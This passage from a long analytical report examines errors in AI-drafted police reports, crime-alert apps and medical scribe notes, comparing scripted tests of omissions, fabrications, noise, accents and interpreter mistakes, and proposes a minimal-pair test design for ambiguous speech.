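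CrimeRadar published a false report of a killing, but a person may have written part of the summary. The entry showed that a user had edited it, but not whether they had changed the headline, the description or the category.

Hardly anyone seems to have challenged the summary. One reader commented "WOW" underneath, and Maul knew of nobody except the news site who had contacted the sheriff's office about it. The app carried a warning that AI had written the text and that readers should check it with official sources. This is a much weaker safeguard than an officer's review, because a deputy who had been at the scene would have known at once that there was no body.

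CrimeRadar has raised other false alarms, and not all of them appear to come from misheard audio. In August it reported a shooting with several victims in Sumrall, Mississippi. Police found no victims, suspects or weapons, but worried residents called, and a school asked whether it should lock down. In October it reported that an 11-year-old boy in Albemarle County, Virginia, had overdosed at school and was not breathing. Medical crews went to the school, but the boy had not overdosed or stopped breathing. In July, CrimeRadar and other apps indicated that someone had shot a police officer in Waco, Texas, but police there were running a training exercise.

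The Waco alert may have summarised the radio traffic accurately. If officers taking part in the exercise talked as though a colleague had been hit, better speech recognition would not have helped, because the software would have needed information showing that they were acting. In Albemarle, a frightened caller may have told the dispatcher that the boy wasn't breathing. Maul said that officers generally pass on over the radio what confused or mistaken witnesses tell them, and that the details change once deputies arrive. A summary that presents early radio talk as fact will sometimes be false even if the transcript is completely accurate.

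Byron Oedekoven, a former sheriff of the same county, thought the software should have produced nothing in the Gillette case. Draft One has an officer to fill in blanks, but an app that publishes directly to the public does not, so when its interpretation is uncertain, the only safe options are to publish nothing or direct people to the recording.

Summarising can also remove context from clear written text. In January 2025 Apple suspended its AI summaries of news alerts after complaints from the BBC and others. One summary turned a BBC story about the darts player Luke Littler winning his world championship semi-final into a report that he had won the title, by leaving out the round. That software is now old, but a short police draft can lose a crucial detail in the same way.

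### Why absurd errors are the ones people hear about

According to Sims, police departments say that Draft One does not hallucinate as ChatGPT does because it outputs only what is in the audio. The Australian draft contradicts this, because the tool wrote the reverse of what the woman said. The frog error came from a film that really was audible, so a tool can produce nonsense even when it uses only what is in the recording.

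An incident can also show how an error arose, if someone can compare the draft with the transcript and the recording, but it cannot show how often such errors occur. To work that out, a researcher would need to know how many drafts the tool had written and how many contained errors, including errors nobody noticed. A police department could count its drafts, since Draft One logs who used it, when, and with which recordings. The errors are much harder to count, because the tool discards the original draft by default and, as EFF points out, keeps no record of which words in the final report came from the software. The final report therefore shows no trace of errors the officer corrected, and any the officer missed look like the officer's own mistakes. If an officer generates several drafts from one recording, nobody can check later whether they differed.

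Counting news stories would not solve this, because one draft can lead to many of them. *Transparency is not a luxury in police AI* (2026), an article by the Australian campaign group Digital Rights Watch, describes the single Utah case as "police officers turning into frogs", in the plural. An incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also lists the case, under the title *AI Police Report Error Claims Officer Turned Into Frog in Utah* (2026). AI wrote the monitor's summary, and the entry names Draft One as the tool responsible, though nobody has established that it was.

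Absurd errors are also easier to notice. Anyone who reads that an officer became a frog knows that it is false, but the Australian officer had to check the footage to discover that the reported threat was false. Sever expects supervisors and records staff to catch faulty reports, but a supervisor who reads that an armed man had threatened a woman's life has no obvious reason to send the report back.

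Even an officer who was at the scene may come to believe a plausible error in the report. The director of Utah's association of criminal defence lawyers told The Park Record that people absorb other people's observations into their own memories, and that an officer could end up testifying to what the software had written. Defence lawyers have a strong motive to look for such errors, but finding them means watching the footage in case after case, and many public defenders are already overworked.

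People also have more reason to pass on an absurd error. Sever could tell the council about the frog because it embarrassed nobody very much. A false threat in a live case involves a suspect, a possible victim and a prosecution that might collapse, so a police department has good reasons not to publicise it. Journalists also prefer absurd errors. FOX 13 first ran its story under a headline about keeping the streets safer, and Techdirt found that on 1 January the station replaced it with one that began "Ribbit ribbit!" Customers had complained by 2024 that Draft One did worse with long interviews, pursuits and traffic accidents, according to Stanley's ACLU paper. A draft that puts a car in the wrong lane could decide who pays for the crash, but it is unlikely to make the news.

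Press coverage could make absurd errors seem more common than plausible ones, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a tool writes 20,000 drafts, of which 10 contain an absurd error and 400 a plausible one. Officers notice all 10 absurd errors and half of the plausible ones. If the press reports one in five of the absurd errors that officers notice and one in 200 of the plausible ones, the public will hear about two absurd errors and one plausible error, although the tool made 40 times as many plausible ones. The 200 plausible errors that officers missed would be in signed reports.

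## Error rates of medical scribes in scripted consultations

Scripted tests can measure how often a drafting tool makes mistakes on a known set of cases, which news reports cannot do. Actors perform a consultation from a written case, a medical scribe drafts the note, and raters compare the note with a checked transcript or a list of facts it should contain. Researchers can examine every draft and test several products on the same recording.

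Testing scribes with simulated visits is older than AI scribes. In *Use of Simulation Based on an Electronic Health Records Environment*, Pranaat, Mohan and colleagues (2017) used such visits to check the work of human scribes, whom some doctors employ to write their notes. Two of the researchers later helped run one of the main tests of AI scribes. Most scripted tests of AI scribes use clear speech in quiet conditions, so they give a baseline for tests that add noise, accents or misleading remarks.

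### How many errors the tools make

For *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro and colleagues (2025) at the US hospital group MedStar Health turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A researcher read the patient's lines and a junior doctor read the physician's, and one of two commercial products produced a draft from each reading. The 44 drafts contained 127 errors, or 2.9 per draft, and 31 of the drafts had at least one. The two products made almost the same number of errors, but the types differed. Omissions made up 83% of the first product's errors and 54% of the second's. A quarter of the second product's errors were irrelevant or misplaced text, which was rare in the first product's drafts.

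The junior doctors who had read the scripts also looked for the errors, and they had no fixed list of what each note should contain. For *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played 14 recorded consultations to five products, on a phone about a foot from the speaker in a quiet room. They checked each note against a list of key facts chosen by two clinical experts. On average, the products omitted or misreported 26.3% of those facts.

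On average, the notes failed on about a quarter of the key facts. They left out about 20%, got about 3% partly right and stated about 3% wrongly. One free product raised the average considerably by failing on 46% of the facts, while the four commercial products failed on between 17% and 23%.

Two clinicians judged that an average of 3.0 errors per note could cause moderate to severe harm if nobody corrected them. The free product raised this average too, with 6.2 such errors per note, while the other products averaged between 1.4 and 3.0. No patient was involved, so these figures describe possible harm.

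Arko, Hudelson and Kumar compared four vendors' products on two simulated visits, one in internal medicine and one in surgery. Omissions made up 71% of the errors, additions 19.4% and incorrect facts 6.5%. These percentages could come from as few as 31 errors, in which case two or three more additions would have changed them noticeably. The best product had an error rate of 12.2%. The product with the shortest notes had the highest omission rate, 24.4%, and the one with the longest notes had the highest addition rate, 7.3%. Five, ten and three items out of 41 would give those three rates, so they are probably percentages of checklist items, as in Anderson and colleagues' test.

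The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that the province's purchasing agency sent two simulated recordings to every vendor seeking its approval. Of the 20 products it approved, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine produced notes containing made-up information, such as "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses. Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health problems in at least one recording.

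These figures are counts of products, so they cannot be compared with errors per note. A single drug name that was hard to hear could explain why 12 products recorded the wrong drug. The counts may also be too low, because the agency did not watch the vendors process the recordings. Vendors had to declare that they had not edited the notes, but they could have generated several and sent the best. Accuracy was worth 4% of the marks, and a vendor could score zero on it and still win approval.

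### Weighing errors by severity

Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, weighted errors by severity, because a simple count treats a missing allergy and a missing brand name alike. Actors performed eight consultations, averaging about seven minutes each, in a mock clinic in Bristol. The researchers gave the recordings to seven products and compared the products' notes with a checked transcript. Four doctors then rated each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal), and the average of their ratings was the error's weight, w.

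Draper and colleagues added up the errors in two ways. The linear score for each error is its weight, w. The exponential score is e^w − e, where e is about 2.718. It gives 0 points for a weight of 1, about 5 for a weight of 2, 17 for 3, 52 for 4 and 146 for 5.

The choice between the linear and exponential scores can reverse a ranking. Suppose one product makes ten negligible errors, each with a weight of 2, and a second makes a single error with a weight of 4, serious enough to delay a diagnosis. On the linear score the first product looks five times worse, with 20 points against 4. On the exponential score it looks slightly better, with 47 against 52. Most patients would probably prefer the ten negligible errors. But Draper and colleagues based the curve on the assumption that a few serious errors can matter more than many small ones, not on patient outcomes, and a flatter curve would favour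 the second product.

Averaging the doctors' ratings first also hides disagreement. If three doctors call an error negligible and the fourth calls it fatal, the average weight is 2.75 and the exponential score is 13. Converting each doctor's rating to points before averaging would give a score of 40. The lower score understates the need to look closely at an error that one doctor in four thinks could kill someone.

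The doctors rated 18.8% of fabrications and 17.6% of wrong facts as severe (a weight of 4 or more), but only 5.3% of omissions. Omissions were so common, however, that they made up 60% of the severe errors. Out of 1,000 errors with the same mix, about 840 would be omissions, 44 of them severe, and about 29 of the other 160 would be severe. A doctor who checks only for false statements would therefore miss most of the severe errors.

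The number of errors depended on the consultation as well as the product. The median was zero for a headache case in which the doctor gave a clear diagnosis and plan, and five for a rash whose cause was uncertain.

### Tracing errors to their source

Anderson and colleagues also compared transcripts from four of the products with professional ones, which helps to separate transcription errors from those introduced later. The products' transcripts averaged 13.9 errors that could have affected the note, but only about a fifth of them did, or roughly three per note. Since the notes averaged about 16 errors across all five products, most of the errors probably arose after transcription. One product made three times as many transcript errors as another, yet its notes contained no more potentially harmful errors than the other's.

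One of the serious errors probably began in speech recognition. A patient with a trapped hernia mentioned taking Stalevo, a medicine for Parkinson's disease that contains entacapone. One product left out Stalevo and replaced entacapone with an epilepsy drug, so a surgeon reading the note would prepare for a patient with the wrong disease. Anderson and colleagues traced many of the medication errors to speech recognition that failed to identify drug names. When a language model receives the wrong name, its input contains little to indicate the mistake.

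The most dangerous error, and the only one the raters thought could kill, seems to be a failure of interpretation. A doctor treating pneumonia with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, said the patient would go into hospital immediately and start on 4.5 g of a named antibiotic. The free product wrote that admission would be considered and that antibiotics would start only if tests confirmed an infection. It left out the drug's name and the dose. The tool turned a firm order into a possibility, the reverse of the error in which police drafts turn "he might have" into "he did". We can't rule out a mishearing, because the product supplied an edited summary instead of a transcript, but one or two misheard words are unlikely to have changed the whole plan.

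The third example is probably a failure of selection. A pregnant woman whose baby was moving less than usual said that she was allergic to aspirin. Two of the five products left this out. The other three recorded it from the same audio, so it was audible. Doctors often prescribe low-dose aspirin in pregnancy, so omitting this allergy is particularly serious.

Some fabrications seem to come from what notes usually contain, much like the brown hair in the Hertfordshire witness statement. In Draper and colleagues' test, four of the seven products' notes on a prostate consultation included a diagnosis the doctor had never proposed, usually benign enlargement of the prostate. That diagnosis is plausible for a man with those symptoms, so a busy doctor could easily miss the error.

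Ordinary ambiguity caused fewer problems than one might expect. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (2026) reports that a clinician asked a simulated patient, "could you hear any voices?" Anyone with normal hearing could truthfully answer yes, but the tool correctly recorded that the patient denied auditory hallucinations. However, a tool in the same study described a patient's mood as "euphoric" when it was not. Hesitant answers may be harder to interpret than idioms. Draper and colleagues suspect that replies such as "no, no, no, no, yes" contributed to the poor results in their more difficult cases.

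### Why omissions dominate

In the four tests that counted errors by type, omissions made up 69% to 84% of the total. This is partly because a note is supposed to leave things out. *For the record* (2026), a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that transcription only has to reproduce what people said faithfully, while writing a note requires judgement about what is relevant and what can safely be dropped. A 13-minute consultation becomes a few hundred words, and any fact left out may count as an omission.

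The products differ greatly in which facts they miss. In Anderson and colleagues' test, only 36% of the key facts were recorded correctly by all five products, 4% by none, and the remaining 60% by some but not all. If the missing facts had simply been hard to hear or understand, the products would have tended to miss the same ones.

Vendors' decisions about length may be partly responsible for the errors. Draper and colleagues found that most products wrote notes of about the same length whether the consultation lasted five minutes or eleven, which leaves less room for each fact from the longer one. But longer notes did not contain significantly fewer errors, and one product wrote 534 words about a rash, much of it repetition.

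The pharmacists' test by Menz and colleagues is an exception. With video, the tool got 46 of 2,160 details wrong, and only 10 of those were omissions. The video helped, but so did the task, because the tool didn't have to decide which details were worth recording.

Researchers' methods also make omissions easier to find than inventions. A checklist of facts that should be in the note will reveal any that are missing, but it won't reveal an invention about something that isn't on the list. Raters must also decide which facts were important enough to include, and doctors may disagree. Draper and colleagues found that products often left out worries about work, dementia or cancer. A doctor treating a rash might not need these in the note, but the patient's regular doctor might.

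### When an omission misleads as much as a false statement

One simulated patient had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and was lethargic, a sign that the condition was affecting the brain. One product wrote that the patient was alert. Another left out the lethargy. Its note contained nothing false about the patient's alertness, but doctors usually record abnormal findings, so a reader would probably assume that the patient was alert. Anderson and colleagues' raters counted both errors among those with potential for severe harm.

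An omission is most misleading where readers expect the record to be complete. If a note lists four medicines, the next doctor will assume the patient takes no others. The same goes for allergies. But if a note leaves out the patient's job, readers probably won't think the patient is unemployed.

A note can also mislead by leaving out a patient's "no". In *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* (Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues, 2026), a cardiologist went through a full list of illegal drugs with a patient, but the note didn't show it. The cardiologist complained that readers sometimes assume a doctor didn't ask about something that isn't in the note. They may repeat the questions or conclude that the doctor was careless. Another specialist in the study described the opposite error, in which the note listed the patient's allergies as "none" although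 nobody had asked. This error is worse because it gives the next doctor no reason to ask about allergies.

Leaving out a few words can make the rest of a sentence false. A neurologist in the same test said that doctors often have several possible diagnoses in mind, but the tools tended to name one. If a doctor lists multiple sclerosis as one of four possibilities and the note gives it as the diagnosis, the note omits the other three and misstates the doctor's opinion.

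### Comparisons with notes written by people

An AI scribe's error rate is hard to judge without comparing its notes with doctors' own. In *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human documentation*, Foo, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran four acted consultations in Australia. Two general practitioners (GPs) played the doctor and typed their own notes while four AI scribes listened. Three other GPs watched the videos and scored all 20 notes out of 50 for qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and brevity, without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes averaged 38 and the AI notes between 40 and 45, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.071).

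Much of the gap comes from one rater, who gave the human notes an average of 27. The other two gave them averages of 46 and 40. Without the first rater, the human notes would average 43 and the AI notes between 44 and 46. Two of the researchers advise Lyrebird Health, which makes an AI scribe. The paper doesn't name the products tested, so readers can't tell whether Lyrebird's was one of them.

The raters also marked the GPs' notes down for hallucinations. One GP recorded a high body mass index when only the patient's weight was mentioned. Another listed a liver function test after saying only "let's get some blood tests done". The doctors presumably knew which tests they wanted, so these entries may well have been true, whereas a scribe that wrote the same thing would have been guessing. Comparing notes with a transcript counts both as hallucinations, which is unfair to the doctors.

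A larger American test had the opposite result. Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five standardised visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. The clinicians' notes scored higher in every case, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). For a visit about chest pain, epocrates, a medical reference service, reports scores of 42.2 for clinicians and 34.8 for AI. Some of the recordings included accents, background noise or masks, according to NEJM Clinician, but clinicians also scored higher on at least one visit with none of these.

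The two results can both be right, because the American clinicians wrote from a recording with no patient to look after, while the Australian GPs had to examine, listen and type at once. The American test shows that a careful person can write a better note from the same audio. The Australian test is closer to the choice a working doctor faces, but it is small and its raters disagreed too much to settle the matter.

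Quality scores are also a poor substitute for counting errors, because leaving out awkward details can make a note clearer, briefer and better organised. In Arko and colleagues' comparison, the product with the highest omission rate tied for the best quality score.

### Objections to the tests

Each test uses only two to 14 cases, and running one recording through 20 products still covers only one case. Because results vary so much between consultations, such as those for a headache and a rash, a different selection could change the average considerably. The tests therefore cannot give a reliable error rate for medicine as a whole. The finding that omissions are the most common error is much more reliable, since it holds across four sets of cases and several ways of counting errors.

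Error rates from scripted consultations could be too low or too high. Acted speech may be easier to summarise than real speech. Biro and colleagues edited their scripts for clarity, while real patients interrupt, mumble and change the subject. Draper and colleagues think their rates may be slightly too low for this reason. Scripted cases can also be harder than real visits. Anderson and colleagues' recordings came from a course for training scribes, and people who write such cases have reason to include many facts worth recording. A real visit to renew a prescription may contain far fewer.

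The researchers mostly don't name the products. Foo and colleagues cite commercial sensitivity and the terms of their ethics approval. Hospitals therefore can't use the rankings to choose a product, and a vendor whose scribe did badly faces little public pressure to fix it. The differences between products still show that good results from one scribe are weak evidence that another will do well. A hospital can also run its own test with a handful of recordings.

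Vendors have also updated their tools. In Glauser (2026), *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*, Henry Li, an emergency doctor who helped develop a scribe, objects that the Ontario tests date from 2024 and that models have become much more accurate since. He is right about the models' accuracy. Draper and colleagues finished collecting notes in January 2025 and Anderson and colleagues in February, so both studies tested tools that are now old.

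*Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Powered Documentation Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, describes a test in which ChatGPT made an average of 23.6 errors per case, 86% of them omissions. Anderson and colleagues, who took cases from the same collection, found fewer errors, 16.4 per case, even though the products they tested also had to transcribe the speech. Omissions still made up 76% of those errors.

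Better models should mishear and misinterpret less often, although a geriatrician told Glauser about a scribe that wrote "Iraq" for "Iran" and recorded that a patient who had two drinks a week drank no alcohol. Omissions may fall more slowly, because they depend partly on how long the vendor wants the note to be and what it tells the model to include. Researchers could test this by playing the old recordings to the current products.

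## Tests that plant misleading speech, noise or accents

Some testers script a consultation with a planted difficulty, such as an interpreter's mistake or a background conversation. The scripts for *Three Ambient Listening Systems in Simulated Dutch-Language Multispeaker and Multidialect Clinical Encounters* include a nurse who interrupts, an evasive patient and a regional dialect. Because the testers know where each difficulty is, they can count how often the draft goes wrong there, which isn't possible with reported incidents such as the Utah frog.

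A test that plants difficulties measures how often a tool fails on those difficulties, not how often its notes contain errors. A tool that mishandles half of interpreters' mistakes may still write mostly correct notes if interpreters seldom make mistakes.

### Interpreters' mistakes

When a patient and a doctor talk through an interpreter, an AI medical scribe records everything twice, once in each language, so the recording contains evidence of any mistake the interpreter makes. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, tested whether scribes use that evidence. They wrote five scenarios with a Spanish-speaking patient and an English-speaking clinician, and planted 20 interpreter errors of kinds that earlier studies had described: nine omissions, seven changes and four additions. Half of the errors distorted what the patient (or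 a child's carer) said, and half distorted what the clinician said.

Three medical students, all native Spanish speakers, acted out the scenes. In August 2025 the researchers played the recordings to two scribes, whose names they withheld. Vendor A's product explicitly supported Spanish, and vendor B's used OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model. Of the 20 errors, 11 reached vendor A's notes and 12 reached vendor B's. Omissions got through most often (six of nine for A and seven of nine for B), followed by changes (four of seven for each) and additions (one of four for each).

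In one scene the patient says in Spanish, "I think I do not hear that well," and then mentions an annoying ringing in the right ear. The interpreter passes on only the ringing. Vendor B's note mentions the ringing and nothing else about the patient's hearing. Vendor A's note adds that the patient has "no other hearing problems", which is the opposite of what the patient said. This gives a doctor a reason not to ask about hearing loss, whereas a doctor who reads vendor B's note might still ask.

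None of the paper's ten examples shows either product warning that the Spanish and the English disagreed. The researchers mainly measured whether an error reached the note, so their results don't show whether either product ever detected a mismatch.

Vendor A's product let through eight of the ten interpreting errors in the patient's speech, and vendor B's let through all ten. For the clinician's speech, the figures were three and two. A tool that followed only the English would produce nearly the same pattern, because the English is the interpreter's faulty version when the patient speaks and the original when the clinician speaks. However, vendor A's product sometimes used the Spanish. It recorded a child's wheezing and the yellow crust on a rash, neither of which the interpreter had mentioned.

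Rabotin and colleagues suggest that the models may favour English because they learned mostly from English data, and that they may also give more weight to some speakers than others, with the clinician first and the patient last. Their test can't separate these explanations, because the clinician always spoke English and the patient always spoke Spanish. Repeating it with a Spanish-speaking clinician and an English-speaking patient would help. Reading the transcripts would also help, because the researchers had only the finished notes and couldn't tell whether the software had failed to transcribe the Spanish or had transcribed it and then left it out.

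Some of the notes that passed the test would still mislead a reader. In one case, a clinician told a patient to take two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter said every four. Both notes gave six hours, so the researchers counted the error as kept out of the notes. But the patient would go home believing that 12 tablets a day was fine. At 500 mg a tablet, that is 6 g, well over the usual adult limit of 4 g. Anyone reading the note would assume that the patient knew the right dose, so only a warning about the mismatch would have protected the patient.

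In another scene, the clinician asks about black stools, which can be a sign of stomach bleeding, or bright red blood. The interpreter asks only about the blood, and the patient says no. Both notes recorded that the patient had denied having either. The researchers counted this as an interpreter error that reached the note. It could equally count as a fabrication by the tool, which applied the patient's answer to the untranslated question about black stools. If false denials like this one don't count, the totals fall from 11 to 9 for vendor A and from 12 to 11 for vendor B.

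The scribes might have made some of the omissions even with a perfect interpreter. For example, Vendor A's note left out the clinician's instruction to use a steroid cream for no more than ten days. The researchers counted this as an interpreter error that reached the note, because the interpreter had left it out too. But the clinician had said it in plain English, and scribes often drop details like this. A second set of recordings in which the interpreter makes no mistakes would show how many omissions the scribes make on their own. Changes and additions are easier to trace to the interpreter. If an interpreter turns "three months ago" into "more than three months ago" and the longer version appears in both notes, the interpreter is the obvious source.

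### Noise and masks

The Veterans Health Administration's comparison of AI scribes with clinicians also included planted difficulties in four of its five recorded visits. EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes, New Study Finds* gives the scores, out of 50, for three of the visits, and Awesome Capital's *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026) gives them for the two with accents.

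| Visit | Planted difficulty | Clinicians | AI scribes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain | Background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain | Patient and clinician masked | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
| Heart failure | None | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |
| Pharmacy | Patient's accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | 3.3 |
| New patient | Both speakers' accents | 41.8 | 38.7 | 3.1 |

The clinicians wrote their best notes from the noisy visit, so people could evidently follow the recording. The AI notes for that visit averaged 20.3 on a scale from 10 to 50, with raters scoring each of ten qualities from one to five.

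That average could mean that every scribe did badly, or that some failed completely while others coped. If six of the 11 had scored the minimum, the other five would have averaged about 33, the same as the AI notes on the visit with no planted difficulty. A hospital with a noisy emergency department would want to know which explanation is right, but Federal Practitioner reports that the researchers' contracts prevent them from interpreting the results for particular vendors.

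The effect of the masks is much less clear. The gap was only 1.8 points wider on the masked visit than on the clear one. The visits also differed in the illness, the speakers and the people who wrote the human notes, any of which could account for the difference.

*Beyond WER* avoids this problem by using the same consultations with and without noise. The researchers took 272 acted consultations, about 52 hours of speech, and mixed in either steady noise from offices, cafeterias and traffic or recordings of other people talking. They transcribed each version with Whisper and had one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models turn the transcript into a structured record. GPT-5.2 then graded each record from 1 to 5 against a list of facts that doctors had checked. A grade of 1 or 2 counted as unsafe, meaning the record had at least one major error that could plausibly put the patient at risk.

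Even without added noise, 13.6% of the records were unsafe. With mild steady noise (speech about 30 times as powerful as the noise), the share doubled to 27.2%, or 74 of the 272 records. The word error rate rose only from 16.5% to 17.3%.

In one pair of transcripts, a patient says he can walk up "3 or 4 flights of stairs" before he gets breathless, but in the noisy version this becomes "three or four steps", which makes him sound seriously ill. In another pair, two hours of pain becomes two days, which could make a possible heart attack look less urgent.

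Background talk did far more harm. At the same mild level, 66.9% of the records were unsafe, rising to 91.5% when the voices were about a third as powerful as the main conversation. With mild background talk, three quarters of the consultations gained at least one new false warning on a safety-critical point. In one transcript, a patient with a sore ankle suddenly says "I take Metformin", a diabetes drug. Background speech caused the error in the frog story in the same way.

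These percentages probably overstate the risk from commercial scribes. The researchers built their own tool, and a vendor's product may filter out distant voices before transcribing. The background talk also ran for the whole consultation, whereas in a real clinic it pauses. An AI model did the grading. The comparison between clean and noisy versions is more reliable than the percentages, because the consultation, the model and the grader were the same in both.

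As a partial fix, the researchers also made the model back up each safety-critical statement with an exact quotation from the transcript, and deleted statements that had none. At the highest noise levels, this cut the unsafe share from 91.5% to 71.0% for background talk and from 40.4% to 33.5% for steady noise. It couldn't do much more because the transcript includes bystanders' words, so a stranger's "I take Metformin" can serve as a supporting quotation.

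In *Impact of acoustic and informational noise on AI-generated clinical summaries* (BMJ Future Health, 2025), one AI scribe made notably more errors, especially omissions, when researchers added acoustic noise. "Informational noise", which presumably means irrelevant talk, affected it less.

### Accents and speech impairments

Of the Veterans' five visits, the two with accented speech had the smallest gaps between human and AI notes, and neither gap was statistically significant. With only three human notes per visit, the test could easily have missed a real difference, but if accents had made the AI notes as much worse as noise did, the difference would have shown.

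*AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, from Draper's group in Bristol, isolated accent more carefully. The researchers had synthetic voices read transcripts of five consultations in American, Chinese, Indian, Irish and Scottish accents, with a neutral voice for comparison. In one version the patient had the accent and in another the doctor did. The words were always the same, so any difference in the notes had to come from the voice or from chance. The researchers also recorded people with Irish, Chinese and Nigerian accents as patients, for a total of 70 consultations. The one scribe they tested made about as many errors with every accent (p = 0.851 for patients and 0.98 for doctors). Most of the errors were omissions, and they were slightly more common when the doctor had a Chinese or Indian accent.

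The same group also had actors play patients with five personalities, such as agreeable and anxious, in four scenarios. The median number of errors ranged from 1.5 for conscientious patients to 3.5 for extraverts, but there were so few consultations that the difference could be due to chance.

Fatapour and colleagues may explain why these results seem to conflict with earlier evidence that speech recognition does worse with some accents. They found that Whisper and a related program, WhisperX, made significantly more errors with non-native speakers' clinical speech, but GPT-4o could repair the transcripts well enough to restore the lost accuracy. A language model that writes a note probably makes similar repairs, since "I have a pain in my shest" leaves little doubt about what the patient meant. Context helps much less with a dose or a surname, and may not help at all with a lost "not". The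 Bristol group found that errors at the ends of words sometimes affected negation.

The synthetic voices also left out much of what makes second-language speech hard to follow. They were easy to understand, and their sentences came from fluent speakers. Real patients who are still learning English may choose an unexpected word, use the wrong tense or switch languages mid-sentence. *Beyond Time Saved*, a proposal for how to evaluate scribes, notes that most published evaluations have mainly involved English-speaking patients in straightforward visits, whereas consultations that mix several languages are normal in Singapore.

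Some speech impairments caused much more trouble than accents. The Bristol group used public recordings of people with five kinds of impairment and counted how many words the scribe transcribed correctly. It transcribed speech affected by a cleft palate almost perfectly, and a vowel disorder made no significant difference. Accuracy fell sharply for phonological impairment, in which a speaker regularly swaps or drops certain sounds, so that "cat" may come out as "tat". The recordings weren't consultations, so the scribe wrote no notes from them. A language model might repair some errors, but it would have to guess far more words than with an accent, and the results would look just as fluent. The researchers advise clinics to decide in advance which patients they will switch the scribe off for.

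### How to test double meanings with minimal pairs

In all these tests, the difficulty comes from the sound or from an interpreter's mistake. Nobody appears to have published a scripted test that plants idiom, sarcasm or double meaning in police, court or social care recordings. Kelley and EFF raised questions about slang and "yeah" but ran no tests. The police demonstrations in Arvada and Heber City used invented incidents, but nobody planted an ambiguous phrase in them and counted the results.

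Such a test would not be hard to build. The best material is minimal pairs, which are pairs of recordings that differ only in a detail that changes the correct record. Suppose a man is giving an officer a statement about his friend Ryan. In one version he says, "Ryan turned up an hour late. I could have killed him." In the other he says, "I hit Ryan harder than I meant to. I could have killed him." The rest of the interview stays the same. The testers can copy the audio of the last sentence from one recording into the other, so that the tool can't use the man's tone to tell them apart.

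In the late-friend version, the record should show that the man was angry with Ryan for being late. In the assault version, it should show that he hit Ryan harder than he meant to and that the blow could have killed him. The worst mistake in the assault version would be to write that he had wanted to kill Ryan, because that would present his alarm at what he had done as evidence of intent, which could change the charge.

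A third version removes the clue: "I hit Ryan. I could have killed him." The man may be expressing shock at his own strength, describing his rage or boasting that he held back. No paraphrase is safe, so the tool should quote him or mark the sentence as unclear.

The testers would then sort each draft into one of four outcomes.

| What the draft does | Late friend | Assault, with the clue | Assault, without the clue |
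|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right reading | Pass | Pass | Not possible |
| Gives a wrong reading | Fail | Fail | Fail, whichever reading it picks |
| Quotes him verbatim | Pass, if it mentions the lateness | Pass, if it includes "harder than I meant to" | Pass |
| Flags the words as unclear | Needless flag | Needless flag | Pass |

The conditions on quoting matter because an accurate quotation can still mislead. If a report says only that the man "stated of Ryan, 'I could have killed him'", a prosecutor would be unlikely to realise that he was talking about Ryan being late for lunch. The testers should also count needless flags separately, because otherwise a tool could pass every test by flagging every sentence.

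A draft might also leave the remark out. This is harmless in the version about the late friend, where the remark is unrelated to the incident, but it is a serious omission in both assault versions.

A tool should get credit for a pair only if it passes both versions. A tool that always treats "I could have killed him" as a figure of speech ignores the context completely, but it would score 50% if each recording were marked separately, which looks like partial understanding. Marking by pairs is fairer because it gives that tool zero. The difference can be large for real models. GPT-5.2 scored 97% on figurative idioms and 35% on literal ones, an average of 66%, but a model with those scores could pass at most 35% of matched pairs.

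Testers should run each recording through the tool many times, because the draft can change between runs. If a tool misreads the assault version in 15% of its drafts, a single run has an 85% chance of missing the problem, while twenty runs have only about a 4% chance. But twenty drafts about Ryan still test only one phrase, so a useful test also needs many different pairs, and more of them to detect rarer failures.

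Some pairs could come from reported errors. In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, Rebecca Andrews, a doctor in Connecticut, describes a patient who said she could try to eat more meat for protein. The scribe inferred that she was vegetarian. In the paired version, the patient would say she could try to start eating meat, which would make the inference reasonable. For social care, a father might say "I have to drag him to school" about a boy who hates mornings in one version, and in the other say the same words and go on to explain the bruise on the boy's arm.

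Other pairs would need to differ in sound. "Uh-huh" and "uh-uh" mean yes and no, and a tool that drops or confuses them could reverse an answer. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of clinical studies, reports that speech recognition failed on more than 94% of "yes/no" cues, probably sounds like these. To test sarcasm, the actor could say "Yeah, he's a great dad" once sincerely and once with contempt. A tool that works from a plain transcript receives the same input both times, so it can't pass by confidently interpreting the remark, but it can pass by quoting the words.

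The testers should save the transcript of every run and also have the language model write a draft from a correct transcript typed by a person. An error that appears only in the draft from the tool's own transcript comes from the speech recognition, while an error that appears in both drafts comes from the language model. A police department could run a small version of this test in an afternoon with two officers and a body camera, if it first set Draft One to keep the original drafts, which the software doesn't do by default.

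## Adversarial tests on written input

Tests that start from text can be far larger than scripted consultations because they need no actors, microphone or mock clinic and can be automated. For example, a researcher can write a program that changes one word in each of a thousand reports, run every version through several language models and have another model mark the results. One test used more than three million prompts. These tests examine only the language model, since the input contains only the mishearings that researchers add. Most use medical text, probably because hospitals have released large collections of anonymised records for research.

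### Altered radiology reports

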